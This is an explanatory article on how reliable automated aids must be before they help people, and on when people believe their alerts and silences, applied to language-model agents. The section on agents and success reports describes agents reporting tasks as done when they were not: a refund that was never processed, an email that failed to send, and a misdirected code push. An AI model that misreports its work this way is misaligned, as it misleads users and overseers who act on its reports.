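# How reliable must an AI agent be to help, and when do people believe its reports? Automation research applied to language-model agents

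## Reliability, compliance and reliance: the terms explained

Researchers in human factors, the study of how people work with machines, have long examined automated aids that are usually right but sometimes wrong, such as cockpit warnings and programs that flag suspicious luggage. They have tried to find out how often an aid must be right before people do better with it than without it (the usual answer is about 70 percent), and how its different kinds of error change what people do. The same questions now arise for language-model agents, programs that use a language model to carry out a task in many steps, with tools such as a browser or a code editor.

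*From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) gives an opening example in which a customer asks an airline's agent to change a booking. The agent's last message confirms the change and adds "refund of $686 processed to your card", but the airline's database has no record of a refund. The customer cannot see the database, so they can either believe the message or wait a few days and check their card statement. Checking takes a little time, and somebody who checks everything an agent does saves less work than they hoped. Not checking costs $686 if the message is false. To choose sensibly, the customer needs to know how often such messages are true, which is different from how often the agent succeeds. Human-factors researchers have had terms for this difference for decades.

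### The four outcomes

The terms come from work on diagnostic automation. *Navigating Imperfect Automation* (Schuler, 2024), a dissertation on how people use such aids, places it in a scheme that Parasuraman and colleagues published in 2000. In that scheme, a machine may gather information, analyse it, choose an action or carry the action out. Diagnostic automation stops after the analysis. It reports the state of the world, fault or no fault, and a person decides what to do.

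If there is a fault, an alert is a hit and silence is a miss. If there is no fault, an alert is a false alarm and silence is a correct rejection. Schuler's worked example has 100 cases, 40 of them with a fault:

| | Fault | No fault | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 32 hits | 24 false alarms | 56 |
| No alert | 8 misses | 36 correct rejections | 44 |
| Total | 40 | 60 | 100 |

All the usual measures of an aid are shares of some part of this table.

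| Measure | Formula | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Reliability | (hits + correct rejections) / all cases | 68/100 = 0.68 |
| Hit rate | hits / (hits + misses) | 32/40 = 0.80 |
| False-alarm rate | false alarms / (false alarms + correct rejections) | 24/60 = 0.40 |
| Positive predictive value (PPV) | hits / (hits + false alarms) | 32/56 = 0.57 |
| Negative predictive value (NPV) | correct rejections / (correct rejections + misses) | 36/44 = 0.82 |

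People easily confuse the hit rate with the PPV because both have hits in the numerator. The hit rate is the share of faults that trigger an alert, and the PPV is the share of alerts that signal a real fault. An operator sees alerts but not faults, so they need the PPV when the alarm goes off. This aid catches four in five faults, but only slightly more than half of its alerts signal a real fault.

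Reliability is the average of the two predictive values, weighted by how often the aid sounds and how often it stays silent: 0.56 × 0.57 + 0.44 × 0.82 = 0.68. Aids that make different kinds of errors can therefore have the same reliability. Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006) built two such aids in *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance* for students who had to watch a gauge for failures. Each aid was right in 48 of 80 cases, or 60 percent. The aid prone to false alarms sounded at all 40 failures and also 32 times when nothing was wrong, so its PPV was 0.56 and its NPV 1. The aid prone to misses never sounded without cause but stayed silent through 32 of the 40 failures, so its PPV was 1 and its NPV 0.56. A student who knew only that the aid was 60 percent reliable could not have known whether to doubt its alerts or its silences.

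### Sensitivity and threshold

An aid's hit rate and false-alarm rate depend on its sensitivity and its threshold. Sensitivity is how well the aid distinguishes cases with a fault from cases without one, and the threshold is how much evidence it requires before it sounds an alarm. Better sensors or algorithms raise the sensitivity. Dixon and colleagues point out that the threshold is mostly the designer's choice. A liberal (low) threshold produces more false alarms, and a conservative (high) one produces more misses.

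A stricter threshold can raise the reliability of Schuler's aid without making the aid any better at telling cases with a fault from cases without. The standard model treats the evidence as two overlapping bell curves of equal width, one for each kind of case. Sensitivity is usually measured as d′, the distance between the curves' centres in standard deviations, which is about 1.1 for this aid. If the designer changes only the threshold, d′ stays the same, but the hit rate can fall from 0.80 to 0.60 and the false-alarm rate from 0.40 to 0.20. The 100 cases then give 24 hits, 16 misses, 12 false alarms and 48 correct rejections. The PPV rises to 0.67, the NPV falls to 0.75, and reliability rises from 0.68 to 0.72.

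### How common faults are

The predictive values also depend on something outside the aid altogether: the base rate, or the share of cases in which there is a fault. Write *b* for the base rate, *h* for the hit rate and *f* for the false-alarm rate. Bayes' theorem then gives

PPV = *hb* / (*hb* + *f*(1 − *b*))

NPV = (1 − *f*)(1 − *b*) / ((1 − *f*)(1 − *b*) + (1 − *h*)*b*)

Keeping Schuler's hit rate of 0.80 and false-alarm rate of 0.40 and changing only the base rate produces these values:

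| Base rate | PPV | NPV | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.02 | 0.997 | 0.60 |
| 10% | 0.18 | 0.96 | 0.62 |
| 40% | 0.57 | 0.82 | 0.68 |
| 80% | 0.89 | 0.43 | 0.76 |

At a base rate of 1 percent, 1,000 cases contain 10 faults. The aid catches 8 of them and gives 396 false alarms. An operator who stops rushing to respond to every alert has understood the situation fairly well. When the aid stays silent, it is almost always right, largely because 99 percent of cases have no fault. An alarm that never sounded would have a reliability of 0.99 here, compared with 0.60 for this aid. A reliability figure therefore means little unless one knows which cases it counts and how many of them had faults.

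Manzey and colleagues used this effect in laboratory experiments from 2014, which Schuler describes. Participants ran a simulated chemical plant with the help of an alarm. The experimenters kept the alarm's sensitivity at 1.09 and its threshold fixed, and varied only the base rate, which moved the PPV from 0.10 to 0.90 and the NPV from 0.98 to 0.41. The alarm was nearly the same detector as the one in Schuler's table, and base rates of roughly 5 and 82 percent reproduce those extremes.

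Laboratory results can mislead when applied to real settings, because real hazards are rare and experimenters make them common. Otherwise a participant might not see one in a whole session. Dixon and colleagues put a failure in half of their trials. At that base rate, Schuler's aid would have a PPV of 0.67. If someone learned in the laboratory to take its alerts seriously and then used the same aid in a plant where one case in a hundred is a fault, about 98 percent of the alerts they believed would be false.

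### Compliance and reliance

A person can follow an aid in two ways, a distinction that goes back to Joachim Meyer. Compliance is acting as if something is wrong when the aid gives an alert, and reliance is acting as if all is well when it gives none. For example, a pilot complies by turning on the carburettor heat when the ice warning lights up, and relies by leaving the heat off when the warning is dark. In *Effects of warning validity and proximity on responses to warnings* (2001), Meyer had students classify cases in a simulated production process with the help of a warning indicator, and found signs that trust in a warning has two dimensions. *Conceptual issues in the study of dynamic hazard warnings* (Meyer, 2004) built a general analysis on the distinction.

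Meyer's analysis also includes a normative claim about what a sensible person would do. Wiczorek, Meyer and Guenzler (2012) state it in *On the Relation Between Reliance and Compliance*: compliance should depend on the PPV but not the NPV, and reliance should depend on the NPV but not the PPV.

Once the alarm has sounded, the operator knows that the case is one of the 56 in the top row of Schuler's table, of which 32 are real. How high that share must be to justify acting depends on how harmful a missed fault and a needless response would be, not on the bottom row. If 12 of the 36 correct rejections had been misses instead, the NPV would fall from 0.82 to 0.55, and the operator would have good reason to watch the gauges while the alarm was silent. The alarms themselves would be as informative as before, since 32 of the 56 would still be real.

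This argument assumes that the operator knows both values. An operator who is still learning how well an aid performs might reasonably take a run of false alarms as a sign that the aid is generally unreliable, and so trust its silences less too. A departure from Meyer's rule therefore isn't always a mistake. Such departures do happen. Dixon and colleagues concluded that the two responses are not entirely independent in practice.

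Operators often have a third option, which is to check before deciding. Schuler uses the term "alarm validity information" for anything that lets them do this, such as a photo, a video feed or a walk to the machine. Checking removes the uncertainty but takes time and attention away from other work. The airline customer can also check, by looking at the card statement.

"Reliance" also has a much wider sense. Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in automation*, use it for depending on automation of any kind. Research on language models generally does the same, so a person who acts on a model's warning and a person who accepts its all-clear both count as relying on it. The same literature uses "overreliance" for accepting output that is wrong. Schuler uses "dependence" for compliance and reliance together, which leaves "reliance" free for Meyer's narrow meaning.

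### Agents and their success reports

The shortest definition of an agent in current use is "models using tools in a loop", which Willison (2025) recorded from Hannah Moran of Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, at a developer conference. The model reads a request, calls a tool, reads the result and continues until it stops. A surrounding program called a harness controls the model's input, its choice of tools and whether it goes on working, according to *Identical Runs, Different Results* (Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka, 2026). Such a system does much more than diagnose, since it also chooses actions and carries them out. It may also succeed at a request once and fail at the same request the next time. One reason is that a language model produces a probability distribution over possible next tokens (words or pieces of words), and the software draws one from it, a step known as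 sampling. Commercial model services still return varying answers when the randomness is set to zero, as Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* explains. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) traces the remaining variation to details of computation, such as rounding and the batching of requests, and to the environment in which the agent works. In its coding runs, attempts at the same task often diverged within the first few percent of tokens, and each attempt then built on its own earlier steps. *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (2025) adds ambiguous instructions, tool errors and timeouts to the causes. On an expense-reimbursement task in *SaaS-Bench* (2026), a test of agents on business software, one model scored 0.80 in one run and 0.10 in another.

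When an agent stops, it usually leaves a message about what it has done. A success report is a message saying that the task is finished, and a false success is a success report that the actual state of the files, database or account contradicts. In an example from *HINTBench* (2026), a benchmark of risky agent behaviour, an email tool returns an error, but the agent tells the user that the email went out. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) describes a less clear-cut case, in which an agent merged some changes, passed 225 tests, pushed a branch and reported "Done". It had pushed the branch to the main repository, but the pull request (the proposed change that the user wanted updated) tracked a different branch in a contributor's copy. An agent's success rate on tasks does not show how far to believe its success reports. Suppose an agent completes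 80 tasks out of 100 and reports success on all 80. If it reports the other 20 as failures, every success report is true, but if it reports them as successes too, one success report in five is false.

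## Pooled studies: where the 70 percent figure comes from

The figure of about 70 percent comes from one paper, *The Benefits of Imperfect Diagnostic Automation* (2007), by Christopher Wickens and Stephen Dixon. Several laboratories had already compared people who had an imperfect aid with people who had none. Some aids had helped and a few had done harm, but it was unclear how often an aid could be wrong before it became worse than no aid. Wickens and Dixon pooled the experiments to find this crossover point, the reliability at which people do equally well with and without the aid. A crossover exists only because people follow bad aids to some extent or spend attention on them, since someone who completely ignored a bad aid would lose nothing by having it.

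### The analysis of 2007

Wickens and Dixon accepted an experiment only if it met four conditions. Rein, Masalonis and colleagues (2012), in *Separation Management*, a technical note for the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), list them:

1. Participants could see all the raw data that the task required. The aid had no information that they lacked, and its presence did not restrict their access to the data.
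2. The experiment had a baseline condition, in which participants worked from the raw data without an aid, and at least one condition in which they also had an aid that was right less than 100 percent of the time.
3. The researchers reported the aid's output in enough detail for a reader to calculate its reliability, ideally with the numbers of hits, misses, false alarms and correct rejections.
4. Participants met the aid's errors in training, or at least heard beforehand that the aid was not perfectly reliable.

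A baggage screener meets these conditions if they see both the X-ray image and a program's verdict on it, could do the job without the program, and know that it makes mistakes. The pooled result does not cover people who see only the verdict or who believe the program never errs.

The paper's abstract gives the number of studies that passed as 20, as does Schuler, while Rein and colleagues give 16. Both counts cover the same 35 comparisons between an aid and a baseline. There are more comparisons than studies because many studies tested more than one level of reliability or measured more than one outcome.

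Wickens and Dixon scored each comparison 1 if people did significantly better with the aid than without it, −1 if they did significantly worse, and 0 if there was no significant difference. A few comparisons scored 2 or −2, all from studies that tested several levels of reliability. For example, if people did worse with an 80 percent reliable aid than with none, and even worse with a 60 percent reliable aid, the first aid scored −1 and the second −2.

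They then fitted a straight line to the scores against reliability. The line rose and crossed zero at a reliability of 0.70, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.63 to 0.77. Reliability accounted for 41 percent of the variance in the scores, which is a lot for a single number describing the aid. The other 59 percent reflects everything else, including the task, the people and how busy they were.

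The scoring is the weakest part of the method. Statistical significance depends on the number of participants as well as the size of the difference, so a trivial benefit in a large experiment can score 1 while a substantial benefit in a small one scores 0. For example, among the experiments that Rein and colleagues later collected, one had a significant benefit of 0.43 standard deviations and another had a nonsignificant benefit of 1.06, so the 2007 scale would give the smaller benefit the higher score.

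### The FAA's re-analysis

The FAA had a practical reason to look at the figure again. Its air traffic controllers had a program called Conflict Probe, which predicts up to 20 minutes ahead whether two aircraft will come too close. The program's alerts appeared only on a secondary display, and the FAA was considering whether to show them on the main radar screen as well. Controllers generally thought the program gave far too many false alerts, so Rein and colleagues looked for a minimum accuracy it would have to reach.

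Rein and colleagues kept the four conditions but applied the second more strictly. They dropped some of the 2007 studies because they had no properly comparable baseline. They dropped others because they compared the unaided participants only with an average over several aids of different reliability, which made it impossible to isolate the effect of any one aid. They then added three studies that Wickens and Dixon had not used, and ended with 34 comparisons from 12 studies. They also replaced the scores with an effect size, Cohen's *d*, which is the difference between average performance with the aid and without it, divided by the standard deviation of performance. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 a moderate one and 0.8 a large one.

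The line that fitted these comparisons best was

*d* = 7.11 × reliability − 4.64

Setting *d* to zero gives a crossover of 0.65, close to the earlier result. On this line, an aid with 0.80 reliability improves performance by about one standard deviation, and an aid with 0.60 reliability worsens it by about a third of a standard deviation.

The agreement with 2007 is less impressive than it looks, because nine of the 12 studies were also in the earlier set and the line fits poorly, with reliability accounting for only 24 percent of the variance. Rein and colleagues tested how much the crossover depended on their particular comparisons by drawing a million random samples of 34 from the 34 comparisons, with repeats allowed, and fitting a line to each sample. The middle 95 percent of the crossovers ran from a reliability of 0.39, at which an aid is wrong about three times in five, to 0.72. This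 interval is probably too narrow, because the procedure treated all 34 comparisons as independent when as many as six came from the same study.

The comparisons closest to the supposed crossover disagree wildly with one another:

| Task | Participants | Reliability | Effect of the aid (*d*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated aircraft flight | Students | 60% | −2.37, −2.23, −1.01, 0.37 |
| Drone operation | Pilots and students | 64% | −0.78, −0.68, −0.43, −0.42 |
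| Air traffic control | Certified controllers | 67% | 0.07 |
| Artificial visual search | Not known | 67% | 2.89, 3.23 |
| Helicopter flight | Pilots | 70% | 0.00, 0.97 |
| Driving | Experienced drivers | 71% | 1.07 |

Aids that were right about two times in three moderately hurt the performance of people operating drones but greatly helped people searching a display for a target. The difference of three percentage points in the aids' reliability can't explain these opposite effects.

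All the harm in the data comes from the first two rows and from a more reliable aid in the same drone study. The two studies involved both came from Wickens and Dixon's own research group and used very similar tasks. One is the gauge-watching experiment by Dixon and colleagues, which had two 60 percent reliable aids. In the other 10 studies, no aid made people worse on average. Rein and colleagues point out that no crossover can be found without the two studies. On their published figures, a line through the remaining 24 comparisons would reach zero at a reliability of about 30 percent, but the least reliable aid in those studies was right 67 percent of the time, so the 30 percent figure is meaningless. If the two largest benefits, both from a visual-search experiment with students, are also left out, the line slopes slightly downward, and more reliable aids appear to help a little less.

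The two studies also differ from most of the others in what participants were doing. Twelve of the 34 comparisons measured performance on a secondary task, such as watching for system failures while flying, rather than on the participants' main or only task. All nine negative effects are among these 12. An unreliable aid may harm performance mainly when people are too busy to check the raw data themselves, in which case the crossover would depend at least as much on divided attention as on reliability. But there are too few studies to separate the effect of divided attention from that of other peculiarities of that group's simulators.

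Rein and colleagues also tested other measures of the aids. Neither the PPV nor the hit rate predicted the benefit better than reliability did, and each accounted for about 3 percent of the variance. Aids with a higher false-alarm rate seemed to help less, but that trend depended on four extreme comparisons and reversed when Rein and colleagues removed them. These results are weak evidence that the PPV is unimportant, because they pool about 30 comparisons across tasks with very different base rates and consequences of a mistake. Pooling could easily hide a real effect within each task.

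### One detector with two reliabilities

Rein and colleagues then applied the criterion of 0.65 to Conflict Probe, but could not tell whether it passed.

FAA engineers had tested the program on recorded traffic from the Washington control centre. Controllers prevent almost all conflicts, so recordings contain very few, and the engineers shifted some flights in time to create more. They counted a conflict when two aircraft came within 5 nautical miles of each other horizontally and 1,000 feet vertically. For cases without a conflict, they took every pair that came within 25 miles and 4,000 feet. This gave about 17,000 encounters. A second test, on Chicago traffic, used slightly wider limits and gave about 11,000.

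When the program gave no warning about two aircraft that passed 24 miles apart, the engineers counted a correct rejection. Controllers would not have worried about that pair anyway, so the lack of a warning gave them no new information. Rein and colleagues therefore calculated reliability twice, once with all the correct rejections and once with none.

| Measure | Formula | Washington | Chicago |
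|---|---|---|---|
| Reliability, all encounters | (hits + correct rejections) / all encounters | 0.964 | 0.948 |
| Reliability, no correct rejections | hits / (hits + misses + false alarms) | 0.192 | 0.244 |
| PPV | hits / (hits + false alarms) | 0.198 | 0.245 |

The same program is thus far above the crossover on the first count, beyond the top of the confidence interval, and far below it on the second, under the bottom of the interval. Its performance is the same in both counts, which differ only in the cases they include.

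The high figure is also less impressive than it seems. The hit rate, false-alarm rate and PPV in the Washington test imply that only about 1 percent of the encounters were conflicts, so a program that never gave an alert would have scored about 0.99, higher than Conflict Probe. The low figure is too harsh because it leaves out correct decisions not to alert, even when two aircraft pass close enough for a controller to wonder about them. Rein and colleagues concluded that a response should raise an accuracy score only to the extent that it gives the controller useful information, and that controllers would have to help decide which encounters to count.

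The choice of measure also affects how much the program seems to have improved. The engineers' changes raised its reliability over all encounters from 0.918 to 0.964, a seemingly modest gain. The same changes nearly doubled the PPV, from 0.105 to 0.198. A controller would notice the difference, because false alarms for each true alert fell from about nine to about four.

The crossover has the same problem, because the laboratory studies behind the 0.65 also differed in which cases they counted. Some reported no correct rejections, and in others correct rejections made up as much as 95 percent of the cases. One aid had a reliability of 95 percent although it caught only 40 percent of the signals, because signals were rare. "Reliability" on the regression's horizontal axis therefore stands for different quantities at different points, and the crossover, where the line crosses zero, is an average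 over them. Comparing a new aid with the crossover requires first deciding which cases to count, and the pooled studies do not settle that choice.

### What people do at each reliability

While the crossover concerns how well people perform, Schuler pooled studies to find out how often people follow an aid, and how often they check it, as its predictive values change. Schuler's search of six digital libraries returned 25,823 records. Removing duplicates and applying criteria much like those of 2007, plus a requirement that participants do two tasks at once, left 22 studies.

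Schuler separated people who followed the aid without checking from people who checked it first. For every 10-point rise in PPV, the share of alerts that people acted on without checking rose by about 7 points. For every 10-point rise in NPV, the share of silences that they accepted without checking rose by about 9 points. So people adjust to an aid's quality in the right direction. They also check less as the aid improves. The checking rate fell by about 5 points for every 10-point rise in PPV and by 9 for every 10-point rise in NPV. This difference may mean that misses lead people to check the raw data more readily than false alarms do, but it was not quite significant (*p* = 0.08).

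The falling line for checking crosses the rising line for following without a check at a PPV near 70 percent for alerts and an NPV near 60 percent for silences. Below these values people mostly check, and above them they mostly follow. Schuler notes how close this is to Wickens and Dixon's 70 percent and takes it as a sign that operators check appropriately, since they check when the aid's errors do more harm than its help does good.

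The match is probably a coincidence. Schuler's 70 percent is a PPV, whereas the 2007 figure is a share of all cases, and the two measures can differ widely, as they do for Conflict Probe. The checking lines also rest on few articles, three for alerts and two for silences, compared with twelve and nine for following without a check. The meta-analysis did not cover performance, so it cannot show that the people who switched at 70 percent were better off.

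Many people may be too slow to stop relying on an aid that is getting worse. Wickens and Colcombe (2007), in *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting*, put the threshold for a useful aid slightly higher, at a reliability of around 0.75. They note that people depend less on an aid as it gets worse, but may go on depending on it below the threshold, even when they would do better to ignore it. They also describe people relying too little on a good aid. When the aid is better than the person, the two together do better than the person alone, but not as well as if the person had followed the aid every time.

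### When the machine also chooses and acts

The aids discussed so far only diagnose. In 2014, researchers in Germany and the United States asked what happens as a machine takes over more of the job. They pooled 18 experiments, each comparing at least two degrees of automation, such as a system that diagnoses a fault and one that also chooses the remedy. Few experiments reported effect sizes, so the researchers ranked the conditions within each experiment and calculated rank correlations, which run from −1 to 1.

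With more automation, people performed better while it worked (an average correlation of 0.51 over 16 experiments) but worse when it broke down and they had to do the task by hand (−0.34 over nine experiments). They also tended to know less about what was going on when more was automated, although the experiments disagreed on this and the average correlation was modest (−0.29).

The trade-off was steepest where the machine went from analysing information to choosing actions. In the six experiments that crossed this boundary, the correlation was 0.68 with normal performance and −0.90 with performance after a breakdown. The second figure is weak evidence, since it seems to come from only two of the six. The researchers' explanation is still plausible. People keep track of the situation when they have to choose each action, and they lose that knowledge when the machine chooses for them.

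Language-model agents are well past this boundary. The 0.70 crossover comes from aids that fall short of it, and there is no pooled estimate for automation beyond it. The breakdowns in the 18 experiments were also noticeable, because the automation stopped working and the operator had to take over. A user gets no such signal when an agent fails and then reports success.

### The person's own ability

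Neither crossover accounts for how well people do the task without help. An aid that is right 70 percent of the time might help someone who would be right 55 percent of the time alone, but hinder someone who would be right 95 percent of the time. More recent pooled studies of people working with AI include this comparison.

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) collected 106 experiments from 74 papers published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured the performance of people alone, the AI alone, and the two together. In more than 95 percent of the systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output. The 370 effect sizes are in Hedges' *g*, a version of Cohen's *d* corrected for small samples.

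People with AI did better than people alone, by an average of 0.64 standard deviations. This is the comparison Wickens and Dixon made, and it suggests that most of these systems were above whatever crossover applied to them. But people with AI did worse than the better of the person or the AI working alone, by an average of 0.23 standard deviations. An organisation that cared only about measured performance would therefore have done better, on average, to let the stronger of the two work alone.

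The average combines two opposite results. When the AI was better than the people, the combination did worse than the AI alone, by 0.54. When the people were better than the AI, the combination did better than either alone, by 0.46. The second result doesn't fit well with a simple theory of the crossover, in which an aid starts to help when it becomes more accurate than its user, because these aids were less accurate than their users and still helped.

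One experiment in the collection shows how this can happen. Participants drawn from the same pool used the same interface and an AI that was right 73 percent of the time, but the task varied.

| Task | People alone | AI alone | People with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Classifying pictures of birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

With the hotel reviews, people on their own were barely better than a coin toss. They gained 14 points from the AI but would have gained 18 by always agreeing with it. With the birds, people on their own were already better than the AI, and with its help they finished well above it. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who know a subject can also tell when the AI is wrong, so they accept its good answers and reject the bad ones, while people who can't do the task can't tell the two apart. The pooled data fit this hypothesis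 but don't test it. If it is right, the benefit of an aid depends on whether the user can recognise its errors, which a reliability figure doesn't measure.

Most of these systems were classifiers, and about 85 percent of the effect sizes came from decisions among a few fixed options. When people produced something open-ended, such as text or images, the combination did slightly better than the better party alone (0.19), but with only 34 effect sizes the gain was not significant. Generative AI has since made such tasks much more common in research. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the analysis for generative AI only. They had AI agents find and read papers and extract the numbers, and they checked samples of the work themselves. The October 2026 version covers 420 papers and 1,955 effect sizes.

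The results are similar to those of the 2024 analysis, although the two share almost no studies. People with generative AI did better than people alone, with an effect size of 0.53, but worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI, with an effect size of 0.35. The second figure rests on only 171 effect sizes, because most experimenters never tested the AI by itself. In a change from the 2024 analysis, generative AI gave people a large advantage over working alone only when it was better at the task than they were, so the encouraging result with the birds may be less typical of current systems. Combinations in which people and AI handled separate parts of a task did better than others. The 2024 analysis had too few experiments to test this, since only three assigned the parts in advance.

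Neither analysis gives a crossover point, because neither relates the benefit to a common measure of reliability. Generative AI often has no obvious measure of this kind, since an essay or a program can be better or worse without being simply right or wrong. The experiments also vary so much that Vaccaro and colleagues warn against applying the averages to any particular case.

### How far the 70 percent figure goes

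The figure is reasonable as a rough warning. There is experimental evidence that a user who is busy with something else may be better off without an aid that is wrong in a third of the cases that matter to them. The evidence comes from two studies, but they measured real losses, some of them very large.

Seventy percent is a poor pass mark, because an aid with a reliability of 0.75 can't be assumed to help. Rein and colleagues said this explicitly about their own field, air traffic control. Only one of their 12 studies concerned air traffic control, and most of the participants were novices at the task, with plenty of room to improve. Experienced controllers already perform at a high level, so an aid that is right 80 or 90 percent of the time might still make them worse simply by interrupting them. An aid that scores close to the crossover can also still be useful. One of the visual-search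 aids was right only 67 percent of the time, and it greatly helped people who had no other task.

The 2007 studies measured how often an aid's diagnosis was right. The closest equivalent for an agent is the share of its final messages that are accurate, including those in which it reports that it failed, so the 70 percent figure also does not apply to the agent's success rate itself.

The only safe way to tell whether a particular aid helps is to compare people who have it with people who don't, on the real task. The FAA did not simply adopt 0.65 as its standard. *Separation management human-in-the-loop simulation* (Willems, Masalonis and colleagues, 2016) describes a later simulation that examined how the factors behind Conflict Probe's reliability, and the placement of its alerts, affected controllers at work.

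## Experiments with alarms: what misses and false alarms do to people

The pooled studies could not separate the effects of misses from those of false alarms, but several laboratories have tested each directly. They gave one group of people an aid whose errors were mostly misses and another group an aid whose errors were mostly false alarms. If people behave as Meyer's analysis recommends, false alarms should weaken only compliance and misses should weaken only reliance. The prediction has mostly held for misses. False alarms often seem to weaken both compliance and reliance, but not in every experiment.

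### Two aids that were right 60 percent of the time

The main experiment is the gauge-watching study by Dixon and colleagues, which also appeared as a journal article in 2007. They divided 32 students into four groups of eight. Each student used a joystick to hold a drifting ball on a target while watching a gauge lower on the screen. The researchers deliberately made the gauge hard to read. A bar showed thousands and a needle showed hundreds, and the student had to add them and decide whether the total lay within a permitted range, such as 5,500 plus or minus 800. The range changed with each 30-second trial. In half of the trials the value left the range, and the student had to press a key as quickly as possible when it did.

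One group worked without an aid. Another had an aid that announced every failure and gave no false alarms. The remaining groups had the two 60 percent reliable aids, one with 32 false alarms in 80 trials and the other with 32 misses. The researchers told the students which kind of error to expect. After each trial, the screen flashed green or red to show whether the student's own answer was right.

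The students agreed with their aids at these rates:

| Aid | True alerts | False alarms | Correct silences | Misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always right | 96% | – | 93% | – |
| Prone to false alarms | 93% | 35% | 92% | – |
| Prone to misses | 100% | – | 82% | 5% |

Students accepted about 11 of the 32 false alarms but only one or two of the 32 misses. Those with the miss-prone aid thus found nearly all the failures it missed, which they could do only by reading the gauge themselves. Their vigilance also led them to report a failure in 18 percent of the trials in which the aid correctly gave no alarm.

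| Group | Sensitivity of student and aid together (d′) | Response time after a true alert |
|---|---|---|
| No aid | 3.03 | 0.91 s (same trials, no alert) |
| Always right | 3.20 | 0.41 s |
| Prone to false alarms | 2.04 | 1.69 s |
| Prone to misses | 2.61 | 0.37 s |

The agreement rates imply that students judged about 82 percent of the trials correctly with the false-alarm aid and about 89 percent with the miss-prone aid. Both groups were far more accurate than their aids. But students with the false-alarm aid were significantly less accurate than students with no aid. Students with the miss-prone aid did not differ significantly from the unaided group.

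The response times show that false alarms reduced compliance. After a true alert, students with the false-alarm aid took four times as long to respond as students with the perfect aid, and almost twice as long as students who had to find the failure by themselves. They usually agreed with the alert in the end, but apparently only after reading the gauge. The 32 misses did not slow students' responses when the miss-prone aid did sound. They responded as fast as students with the perfect aid, which is sensible, since the miss-prone aid's alerts were always true.

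Dixon and colleagues measured reliance by how well students tracked the ball before any alert or failure, since a student who trusts the aid's silence can ignore the gauge and concentrate on the ball. As expected, students with the miss-prone aid tracked worse than those with the perfect aid. So did students with the false-alarm aid, even though that aid never missed a failure and they could safely trust its silence. Average tracking error was 243 with the false-alarm aid and 182 with the miss-prone aid, but with so few students this difference was not significant. Dixon and colleagues concluded that false alarms weaken reliance as well as compliance, and that they do more damage overall than misses.

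The evidence on compliance is strong, but the evidence on reliance has a weakness, because students may have glanced at the gauge before an alert just to prepare for it. The false-alarm aid sounded in 72 of the 80 trials, so students could be fairly sure at the start of a trial that an alert would come within seconds and that they would have to read a difficult gauge to judge it. Dixon and colleagues doubted this explanation because preparation should have made the students faster, and they were slower. But they were slower than people who did not need to check at all, so some of the glances may still have been preparation.

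### Where pilots looked

Two of the three researchers had already run similar experiments with simulated drones. In those experiments, misses affected only reliance, while false alarms seemed to affect both reliance and compliance. But each pilot encountered only two or three errors of the more common kind, and the researchers concluded at the time that compliance and reliance were relatively independent.

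In *Pilot Dependence on Imperfect Diagnostic Automation in Simulated UAV Flights*, Wickens, Dixon and colleagues (2005) added an eye tracker, which measures attention more directly than tracking error does. Their 39 student pilots flew a simulated drone to a series of targets, searched a camera image for small camouflaged objects, and watched gauges for system failures. The pilots again worked with no aid, a perfect aid, an aid prone to false alarms or an aid prone to misses. The researchers called both imperfect aids 60 percent reliable because each made four errors in a session with ten failures. This figure leaves out the long stretches when nothing was wrong and the aid was correctly silent.

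| Aid | Time looking at gauges | Time looking at camera image | From alert to first look, when busy | Failures detected, when busy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13.0% | 50.0% | – | 92% |
| Always right | 5.7% | 58.7% | 4.5 s | 100% |
| Prone to false alarms | 11.3% | 56.4% | 16 s | 42% |
| Prone to misses | 18.6% | 45.5% | 4.0 s | 58% |

Pilots with the miss-prone aid looked more at the gauges and less at the camera image. They looked at the gauges even more than pilots without an aid did, but they still detected fewer failures when they were busy. Pilots with the false-alarm aid took 16 seconds to look at the gauges after an alert, and then took about seven seconds longer on average to respond than pilots with the perfect aid. At least two-thirds of the alerts were real, so the delay usually held up the response to a real failure.

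The eye movements also fit the idea that false alarms weaken reliance. Pilots with the false-alarm aid looked at the gauges about twice as much as pilots with the perfect aid, even though their aid alerted them to nearly every failure. Wickens and colleagues suggest that the false alarms made pilots suspicious of the aid in general. But the effect was limited, since these pilots looked at the camera image almost as much as pilots with the perfect aid did.

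When pilots had little else to do, every group detected every failure. The groups differed greatly only when a failure occurred while pilots were closely inspecting a target, and this difference is based on a handful of events per pilot.

An alarm's misses may take up people's attention even when the alarm helps overall. In *Operators' adaptation to imperfect automation*, four groups had miss-prone alarms that were about 69 to 94 percent reliable, and all of them monitored better than a group with no alarm. But the group with the least reliable alarm had to work harder to do so, and did relatively worse on another task.

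### Experiments that disagree

More false alarms can also make people do better. In Wickens and Colcombe's *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting Associated With a Cockpit Display*, student pilots did a tracking task, a simple stand-in for flying, while a small traffic display showed other aircraft. An alert warned of any aircraft the system expected to come within three miles, and the pilot had to click on that aircraft to choose a way around it. Twelve pilots used a system with ten misses and ten false alarms among 80 aircraft. Another twelve used one with a lower alert threshold, which had four misses and 16 false alarms. Both systems were right about 75 percent of the time.

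Pilots with the lower threshold were much better at telling conflicts from harmless traffic, with a sensitivity of 3.38 compared with 1.89. Their tracking error was about 11 percent lower. They responded no more slowly on average, although they responded about a second later when the tracking was easy.

The predictive values help explain the difference from the gauge experiment. With the lower threshold, the PPV fell only from 0.78 to about 0.70, while the NPV rose from 0.71 to above 0.80, so the pilots could trust silence more and alerts only slightly less. Dixon and colleagues' false-alarm aid, by contrast, had a PPV of 0.56. Wickens and Colcombe warn against applying their result to systems in which most alerts are false, as is common when real hazards are rare.

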